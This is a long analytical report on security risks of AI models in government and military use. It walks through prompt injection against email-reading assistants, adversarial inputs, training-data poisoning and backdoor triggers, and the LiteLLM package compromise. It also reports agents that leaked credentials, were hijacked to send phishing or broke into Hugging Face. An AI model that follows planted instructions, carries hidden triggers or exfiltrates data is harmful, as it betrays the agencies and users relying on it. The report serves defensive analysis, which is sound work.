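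Restricting the data would help with both problems, because models would have less to memorise and analyse. Whittaker told Defense One that broader American privacy laws could greatly reduce adversaries' access to personal data. Such laws could also limit what data the US government buys. Khlaaf and colleagues worry that agencies will buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and train models on it.

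Privacy laws would do less to protect information that people publish themselves. Lermen and colleagues point out that the posts that identify people also make online communities worth joining. An army can tell soldiers not to name their base, but a soldier who has already named it online can't be sure that deleting the post removes every copy.

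## AI models inside government and military systems

In most of the cases so far, the attackers supplied the model. Institutions that install their own models give attackers a new target, and many are installing them quickly. In September 2026, the US military's AI platform had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

### Where agencies use models

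GenAI.mil is the AI platform for staff of the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. It opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. All three may handle controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which officials must review before release. Much of the work is ordinary office work. For example, the department suggests Grok for market research by purchasing staff and for managing supply chains.

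Staff can also build agents on GenAI.mil. In May, the War Department said that 1.3 million people had used the platform in its first five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. It also announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would put their AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) notes that one of the two network levels holds information classified up to secret, and that it wasn't clear how the department would use the tools.

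Some military AI agents will have the power to act on networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force at Army Cyber Command has planned a cyber protection team made up of agents. A separate Army pilot, Project Griffin, aims to build agents that read data from the service's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber work, warned that if the Army has vulnerable agents "roaming around", an adversary can attack them.

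Intelligence agencies use commercial models too. The best-known case is the NSA's access to Mythos Preview. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that outsiders also gained access to this restricted model through a contractor.

Among civil agencies, the Department of Homeland Security has an internal chatbot called DHSChat. Gadget Review's *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT* reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, got permission to use the public ChatGPT instead and uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only". The files left the department without any attack, and an internal chatbot can't prevent this when officials use a public one instead.

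### Instructions and data in the same channel

A conventional email program only displays a message, because its instructions are in its code. A language model receives the developer's rules, the employee's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next from all of them. A developer can put labels around the email, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make a model less likely to follow orders that appear between the labels, but can't guarantee that it won't.

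Prompt injection is hard to remove. It looks similar to *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website's database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database can never run the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's NCSC in December 2025, argues that no such fix exists for language models because they draw no distinction between data and instructions. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, thinks the problem may never be fully solved.

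The article recommends treating a language model as "inherently confusable". Security specialists call a program a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into misusing them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage when it does. Filters that look for known phrases help little, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

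David C's argument applies to current language models, but would not apply to a design that gave instructions a separate channel. Waiting for such a design would be risky, though. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected them. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if organisations build models into most of their software as carelessly.

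### An assistant with three abilities

Suppose a ministry gives each official an assistant that can read outside email, search internal files and send messages. A stranger emails an official with a question about a conference. Further down, the stranger asks for files about an upcoming trade negotiation and gives an address to send them to. The official doesn't read that far before asking the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant treats the stranger's request as an instruction, finds the files, sends them and produces a normal-looking summary.

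The theft needs all three abilities.

| Ability the ministry removes | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|
| Reading outside email | The stranger's instructions never reach the assistant |
| Searching internal files | The assistant has no negotiation files to send |
| Sending messages | The assistant finds the files but can show them only to the official |

The chance of theft is the chance that the assistant reads the attacker's instructions, multiplied by the chances that it then follows them, finds the files, and can get them out. Better training lowers the chance that it follows the instructions. Removing its ability to read the instructions, find the files, or send them out reduces the chance of theft to zero, however cleverly the attacker writes. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of these three abilities the "lethal trifecta".

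Removing an ability from an assistant can take more than switching off one feature. Outside text arrives in CVs, web pages and shared documents as well as email, and an internal file may contain a paragraph that somebody pasted from an email. An assistant with no "send" button can still leak data if its replies can load pictures from a website, because the request for a picture can carry text to whoever runs the site. The rule covers only theft, so an assistant that follows it but reads outside email and can delete files could still destroy records.

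Officials will also want all three abilities, because a useful assistant has to read a question, look up the answer and reply. David C relays a simple compromise in which a model handling text from someone has only that person's privileges. A stranger can't search the ministry's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it is processing the stranger's email. The ministry could use one assistant for outside mail and another for internal files, or require a person to approve every outgoing message, though approval works less well when an official has fifty messages to approve in a morning.

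In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed that an attack of this kind had worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. A specially written email could make Copilot leak sensitive information from the victim's organisation without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May and knew of no customers harmed by it. The fix blocked this particular attack, but Copilot still has to read emails from strangers, which could contain other attacks.

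A more recent case involves all three abilities but no known attacker. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation that relied on unnamed sources. An employee of the consulting firm Accenture reportedly connected a personal Claude Code account to a system used by several intelligence agencies. The employee gave the agent their login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent had administrative access and an internet connection for two months, and it appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had rated that site as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers make a coding agent steal credentials.

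Accenture says an independent investigation found that the allegations had no merit, and the Pentagon won't comment on its networks. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's investigation, says WIRED had no evidence that hackers entered classified systems. But experts told WIRED that unclassified details can reveal secrets when combined, and that staff sometimes test code on the unclassified network before moving it to a classified one.

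Deciding not to install a model may not protect an agency from the model's flaws. The Pentagon had banned its staff from using Claude, but a contractor's employee brought it in anyway, according to WIRED's sources.

### How often the attacks work

In a public contest in the spring of 2025, participants sent 1.8 million prompt injection attacks to 22 AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that more than 60,000 of these attacks, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Participants could keep trying, however, and for most of the forbidden actions, nearly every agent broke its rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant to the attacks.

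Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows the effect of repetition more clearly. The security company Gray Swan built a test that measured how often at least one attack succeeded within a given number of attempts. The last column below shows the rates expected if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
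|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. In more than a third of cases, even 100 attempts failed. A ministry's assistant may be one of these hard cases, but the ministry can't easily tell in advance.

Both sets of figures predate several generations of models that developers trained to resist injection, so the rates for the best models of late 2026 may be much lower. But an attacker doesn't need a high rate. If one email in 1,000 worked, someone who wrote to 5,000 officials could expect five successes. The emails cost almost nothing to send, and the ones that fail look like spam.

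The risk also depends on the number of agents. The War Department hasn't said how many of its hundreds of thousands of agents can read outside text, search internal data and send messages. If there were 200,000 agents and one in 1,000 had all three abilities, an attacker would have 200 targets. Someone has to set each agent's permissions, and most people building agents on GenAI.mil are not security specialists.

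### Inputs that mislead without giving orders

An attacker can also make a model reach the wrong conclusion without giving it any instructions. With images, the attacker changes many *pixels*, the dots that make up a picture, by amounts too small for a person to notice. A simplified model shows why this can work. Suppose a program gives each pixel's brightness xᵢ a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

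s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The program reports a vehicle if the score s is above zero. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a negative weight and darkens every pixel that has a positive one, each by a tiny amount ε. Every change lowers the score, and the total drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

If a picture has a million pixels and every weight has a size of 0.001, changing each pixel by 0.4% of full brightness, in the direction chosen to lower the score, reduces it by 0.004 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 4. A vehicle that scored 3 now scores −1, and the program misses it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.004. This is why a program can work well on a grainy photograph and still fail on a doctored one that looks perfect.

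Foundation models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but researchers have found related weaknesses in them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) surveys attacks on image-reading models separately from attacks on text-only models. An attacker can also put written instructions in an image, which is a form of prompt injection.

On a battlefield, an attacker can rarely edit the image itself. An army that wants to hide a vehicle from a drone can change only the vehicle, for example by painting a pattern on it, and the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different weather. The army may also not know which model the enemy uses, in which case it would have to design the pattern against another model and hope that it also fools the enemy's. This makes the attack harder than sending an email, and armies have cheaper ways to fool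 cameras, such as nets and inflatable tanks.

Reports are easier to tamper with because anyone can write one. Kawada and Kellis found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) that models trusted an answer more when it was labeled as a tool's output. Wrong answers that resembled the model's own usual mistakes were the most convincing. An adversary might therefore present a false sighting of troops as sensor output. A planted report can also fool human analysts, but they may disagree about it, whereas copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake.

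### How safe is safe enough

The AI Now Institute's two papers on military AI make the broader case against building such models into defence systems. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models necessarily widen the attack surface of military systems and the infrastructure connected to them. They point to malicious inputs and to the many workers who choose training data and rate a model's answers, any of whom could deliberately do it badly. An adversary could also plant hidden behaviour during training. Military engineering normally requires *traceability*, a record of every component from its origin to its use, which nobody can provide for text scraped from the whole web.

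Some of the paper's claims are too strong. For instance, it says researchers have shown that it is always possible to construct attacks that work on every existing foundation model. The contest results support the weaker claim that a persistent attacker can fool most models on most tasks, but even that is worrying for the military.

The second paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), discusses what level of risk would be acceptable. It contrasts AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop methods for setting a limit on risk before judging a design. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should add at most one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should calculate the risk and a democratic society should decide how much to accept.

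Engineers express such limits for protective equipment as *safety integrity levels* (SILs), which set how often the equipment may fail when someone needs it. The last column applies each level to a plant with 1,000 dangerous situations over its lifetime.

| Level | Allowed failure rate | Failures in 1,000 dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
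| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5 against a single injection attempt would fall within SIL 1, the weakest level. Against ten attempts, the model would not meet even SIL 1. The comparison is loose and, if anything, overstates the model's reliability, because these levels are meant for equipment that fails by accident, while an attacker chooses the input most likely to cause a failure.

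According to Khlaaf and Myers West, no legislature or regulator has set comparable limits for military AI, so AI companies in effect set their own. The companies test general abilities and *red-team* their models, which means trying to provoke harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West consider both a poor substitute for testing a particular system for a particular job. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody certifies a vehicle as safe in general. They also cite Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models. The task force took the general approach to evaluation, and a unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it.

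The criticism is right about targeting, weapons and anything else that can kill. It is less persuasive about most of what GenAI.mil does. By the paper's own reasoning, safety depends on the use, so a model that helps a logistician compare suppliers doesn't need a failure rate as low as a reactor shutdown system's. But uses can change, and the same agent might compare suppliers in March and order parts by June without anyone deciding that it now needs a stricter test.

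The Army's plans for Project Griffin require its AI agents to distinguish real threats from false alarms and keep a complete record of every action. Administrators must be able to stop pending actions within seconds and undo completed ones. They can also set "confidence thresholds", which determine how much confidence an agent needs before it responds but do not directly limit its error rate. An agent that overestimates its own accuracy could pass a 99% confidence threshold and still cut off the wrong machine one time in ten.

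### Should the armed forces have their own models?

Because nobody can trace what went into a commercial model, Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models. They want governments to assess whether a military could build models without relying on commercial ones. They quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

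Pentagon officials value having the strongest models available. In a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August, they said that the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI despite its ban on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders had earlier realised that Anthropic was indispensable and that they might lose access to it. A model trained only on data that the military could trace would probably be weaker, because it would have far less to learn from. Using it would create a security risk of its own, because a military that searches its software with a weaker model than its attackers use will miss some of the flaws they find.

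A separate model would also keep many of the same flaws. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that it would still make errors and that outsiders could still extract data by studying its answers. It would remain vulnerable to prompt injection, which comes from how language models read text and has little to do with who trained them. Even if the Navy knew the origin of every sentence in the training data, its model could still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

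Access limits also help, with either kind of model. The ministry in the example could use the most vulnerable model on the market and lose no files through it if the model had no way to send them. Limits also cost less than training a new model, and an agency can apply them right away. But they work only if people follow them, and staff under pressure to work faster have reasons not to. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion article, argues that putting corporate AI into everyday military work erodes discipline. The Accenture case is an example of this, if it happened as WIRED's sources say.

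As a compromise, the department currently runs commercial models on closed, classified networks. These copies are separate from the public ones but have the same training. The separation protects fairly well against theft, because a model tricked by an outsider can't easily send data out of the network. It does less to protect the quality of intelligence work. Analysts on those networks read intercepted messages and captured documents, many of them written by the adversary. A hidden instruction in a captured document might make the model leave a missile site out of its summary.

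For most office work, limits on access help more than training separate models would. The case for separate models is strongest where a wrong answer can kill and the job is narrow enough for a smaller, traceable model, such as recognising one type of vehicle in images from one sensor. An army could test such a model against a fixed failure rate, which nobody knows how to do for a general assistant.

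### The strike on a school in Minab

At the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American forces were choosing targets with the help of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

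Nobody has alleged that an adversary tampered with the system or its data. On the available evidence, the Minab strike was an error, and it doesn't show that installing AI gave anyone a new way to attack the United States. It is also unclear whether a foundation model contributed. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

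Errors and exploitation also need different remedies. If the target list was out of date, the remedy is newer data and someone with the time and authority to question a target, and protection against prompt injection would not have helped. If an enemy had planted the false information, newer data from the same source might have been just as false, and investigators would have had to find out how the enemy did it.

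If officers accepted an old record of a building without checking it because it came from a computer, they might have accepted a forged one for the same reason. An enemy who wanted to discredit the United States could try to get a school or a hospital onto a target list, and would be more likely to succeed against a force that approves a thousand targets a day than against one that examines ten. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this. But an investigation limited to whether the software worked correctly would miss the weakness, because software can work correctly even when the record it uses is false.

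## Tampered training data, open models and software packages

A ministry can control what its AI assistant reads and sends, but other people shaped the model before the ministry installed it. Any of them could have tampered with their part, including the developer's staff, outside contractors, volunteer programmers and the millions of strangers whose writing ended up in the training data.

### Where a model comes from

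Suppose the ministry buys a translation assistant. The supplier probably adapted a *base model* that another company trained on text from the public web.

| Stage | Who could interfere |
|---|---|
| Collecting text from the web | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the developer collects |
| Writing and rating example answers | Contractors' staff, or a spy among them |
| Training the base model | The developer's employees, or a government that can give them orders |
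| Adapting the model for a product | Any company that modifies and resells it |
| Connecting the model to other programs | Anyone who can tamper with the software packages involved |
| Storing and running the model | The company that hosts it, or someone who breaks into that company |

The base model's developer may know nothing about the later stages, while the ministry may know little about the early ones. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

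Attackers can also add false documents to a collection that a trained model searches before it answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers this method along with attacks on training.

### Why military buyers want a record of every part

Armed forces have practical reasons to require traceability. If a batch of bolts is faulty, an air force needs to know which aircraft contain those bolts. Records can also show that a part came from a hostile country, or that it differs from the one that passed the tests.

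The software equivalent is a *bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. In November 2026, the chairmen of two US House of Representatives committees proposed a similar list for AI and a standard for recording where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list.

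A list of components is less useful for training data, because it can identify a collection of web pages but nobody can vouch for the author of each page. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the hardware and software in AI systems are familiar and that existing reviews largely cover them. The training data sets AI apart and matters most, because it determines how the model behaves, but ordinary traceability methods work least well on it.

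Releasing a model publicly doesn't necessarily solve this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers release the code, training data and parameters, from open-weight models, whose developers release only the parameters. A buyer can run an open-weight model but can't trace what went into it. Checking the file's hash can confirm that nobody has altered the model since its release, but not that the training data was clean.

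### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

*Data poisoning* means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. It can create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a programming model might write safe code unless a request mentions a particular ministry. Ordinary tests would miss this because the testers wouldn't know to mention the ministry.

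Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that 250 documents were enough. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

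The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so a poisoned model should produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They measured this with *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

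The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share. This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to remove the backdoor.

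If this holds for larger models, poisoning gets easier as developers collect more data, because an attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would make up about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of training data that poisoned the largest models they tested.

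The team also tested a more worrying behaviour by training two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the team increased the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker would need access to the data used for this later training, which developers often get from contractors. A spy could infiltrate those contractors, but there is less research on how practical that would be.

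### What the experiment leaves open

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a leading chatbot. The poisoned models produced gibberish, which is a nuisance, but a spy would want a model to leak files or write code with a flaw they could exploit. Souly and colleagues did not test such behaviour and say that it might take more documents to teach. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, and gibberish is probably one of the easier things to filter out.

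The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior.

Other research gives some reason to worry about larger models. Souly and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning, and Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models. However, Hubinger's team did not insert the backdoors during the original training. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did, and their backdoor, which made models produce gibberish, survived later training, but their largest model had 7 billion parameters.

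Finding a backdoor by trial and error is impractical if the trigger is well chosen. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token triggers, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 250 years to try them all. Getting close to the trigger doesn't help either, because the poisoned models in the study behaved normally when given a phrase that merely resembled it.

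Developers can instead search the training data for suspicious documents, but Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) taught a model to give a secret response to a particular prompt without including either in the data. Researchers have also held a competition to find backdoors in models, but the contestants knew that the backdoors existed, whereas a ministry checking a model wouldn't know whether it had one.

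Limits on access protect against an undiscovered backdoor too, though a translation assistant that can't leak files could still mistranslate a document.

### The attack on LiteLLM

Attackers can tamper with the software around a model instead of poisoning the model itself. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use many AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two versions of it containing malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, the malware stole login credentials, spread through cloud systems and installed a backdoor so the attackers could return.

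The attackers got in by first tampering with Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's developers used in their automated build process to check software for vulnerabilities. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how this gave them the credentials to publish new versions of LiteLLM. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* adds that the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, bypassing the project's usual release process. Someone who checked only the project's public source code would therefore probably have seen nothing wrong.

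A bug in the attackers' malware helped expose it, and without that bug it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that the bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it infected. OpenSourceMalware also credits a user who found a suspicious file after installing a different package that depended on LiteLLM. PyPI blocked LiteLLM after about three hours.

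It is hard to say how many organisations the attack affected. People and automated systems download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day, so three hours would normally bring about 425,000 downloads, but many of those would have been of older, safe versions. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives an early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials, but one machine can hold dozens of credentials. Integrity360 names Stripe and Netflix among the organisations that use LiteLLM, but they may not have installed a bad version.

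Several popular tools for building AI agents include LiteLLM, so an agency could have been running it without knowing. With a software bill of materials, its staff could have checked for the two bad versions within minutes.

Criminals have attacked software packages this way for years, so the method isn't specific to AI. But a package that connects programs to AI services is an attractive target because it often handles the keys to many of those services. Security professionals quoted in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) expect to be finding and patching such holes "forever".

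### Chinese models in American products

The proposal for an AI bill of materials came from an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining why American companies use these models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. The committees found that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

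Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also uses them to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Over the preceding year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public library of open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because one download can serve millions of customers or none.

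The chairmen's warning combines three separate worries. A developer might have planted hidden behaviour in a model, a model might be easy for outsiders to manipulate, and American institutions might come to depend on a rival state's products. A model without planted behaviour could still follow instructions in a stranger's email, and a perfectly secure model could still leave its users dependent on China.

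### Evidence of planted behaviour

There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has hidden a backdoor in an open-weight model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to find. The committees' report also has a classified annex, whose contents are unknown.

The most suggestive finding is CrowdStrike's November 2025 report that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minority groups. The title of *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, raises the possibility that the flaws are deliberate.

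An accident could also explain the result. DeepSeek's models follow the Communist Party's line on these subjects, and training them to do so may have made their other work worse whenever the subjects came up. A saboteur would more likely want the model to produce the same exploitable flaw each time, triggered by something specific to a valuable target. Whatever the cause, an aid group working with one of these minorities would get less secure software.

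Political censorship is better documented. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Anyone can test for this, so it isn't a covert backdoor, but a foreign ministry that tested the model only in English and then used it to summarise Chinese news could miss the censorship.

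People other than Chinese developers could also change an open-weight model. The committees report an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. If removing safeguards is that cheap, a dishonest reseller could probably afford to add unwanted behaviour too, and could do so just as easily to an American model.

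### Tests of resistance to attack

Much firmer evidence shows that some Chinese models have been easy to manipulate. In 2025, NIST published tests in which agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. GovConExec reports that the hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or stole credentials in the test environment.

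GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), resisted hijacking much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read. None of the 31 publicly available attacks ever hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking therefore depends on the model and its age as well as its country of origin, and a 2025 assessment of DeepSeek is weak evidence about the models a company might download today.

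Other alarming figures come from tests in which the user is the attacker. DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a known trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. These results matter for the break-ins described earlier, but they don't show whether an agency's own assistant would obey a stranger.

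### How hard the models would be to replace

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing radios on thousands of towers is much harder. Finding the models may be the bigger problem, because people can rename and modify them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending records are little help in finding them. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer.

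CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese open models gives the Communist Party leverage and spreads security flaws, even when no one in Beijing acts. The leverage would come from later versions, because China can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that lost access could keep its old model but would gradually fall behind its competitors.

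The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models, because the best American one ranked tenth in a list they cite, behind six Chinese models. A ban would reduce dependence on Chinese models and keep out some that are easy to hijack, but it would not address poisoned web pages or tampered packages, which can also affect American models.

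### What open weights let a buyer check

The main argument for using these models is that a company can run them on its own computers and examine them. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Airbnb said its Chinese models operate only through approved US-based providers. The committees accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. But an agent with internet access could still send data anywhere.

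Open weights also make testing more reliable. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and warned that tests through Zhipu's online service might give different results. A company can change a model it hosts after a buyer has tested it, but it can't change a copy the buyer has downloaded. In this respect, a buyer can check an open-weight Chinese model more thoroughly than a closed American one.

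A model's parameters are much harder to examine than a program's source code. War on the Rocks notes that today's models often have tens of billions of parameters, which nobody can easily inspect for anomalies. A buyer can test a downloaded model extensively and still never find the trigger that activates a backdoor.

Defenders also benefit from a capable model they can run themselves. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, where many developers publish and download open-weight models, GLM-5.2 helped contain the breach, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). Under the proposed ban, a federal agency in the same position would need a waiver or an American model that could do the same work.

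## Dependence on a few AI companies

An agency that gives up Chinese models has only a few American suppliers to choose from. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, for example, offers chatbots from three companies. When many institutions rely on the same model, they are all exposed if it has a flaw, someone steals it, or its developer has a dispute with the government.

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues compared foundation models to operating systems, because many applications are built on both and inherit their flaws. They called each foundation model a *single point of failure*, meaning a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. If someone poisons a base model's training data, for instance, every product built on that model may be affected. Models are also harder to fix than operating systems. Programmers can usually find the faulty line of code in an operating system and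 send everyone a correction, but a language model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email doesn't come from any single line.

### Fifty agencies and one model

Suppose 50 agencies each run a separate system with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one agency has a failure each year (50 × 0.02 = 1). If all 50 share one model with the same 2% chance of failing, the average is still one agency a year, but any failure affects all 50 at once.

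| In a given year | 50 separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agencies that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agency fails | 36% | 98% |
| Chance that five or more agencies fail | 0.3% | 2% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | Practically zero | 2% |

Agencies that share a model will have many more years without an outage than agencies with separate systems, which may make the shared model look safer than it is. When it does fail, no agency can cover for another, and there are too few repair staff. Suppose each system, shared or separate, has a 2% chance of failing each year, and a repair team can work on five agencies at a time and needs a week to restore them. With 50 separate systems, the average loss is about one agency-week a year. If all 50 agencies share a model and it fails, they wait 5.5 weeks on average, for a total loss of 275 agency-weeks. Given the 2%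 chance of failure, that averages 5.5 agency-weeks a year, over five times the loss with separate systems.

Attackers choose their targets, so the 2% chance of failure, which assumes accidents, is probably too low for a shared model. Suppose an attack costs $5 million, has a 50% chance of success, and is worth $1 million for each agency it reaches. Attacking one agency would lose money, but attacking a model shared by 50 agencies would be worth $25 million on average. An attacker with a working exploit could also save it for a crisis.

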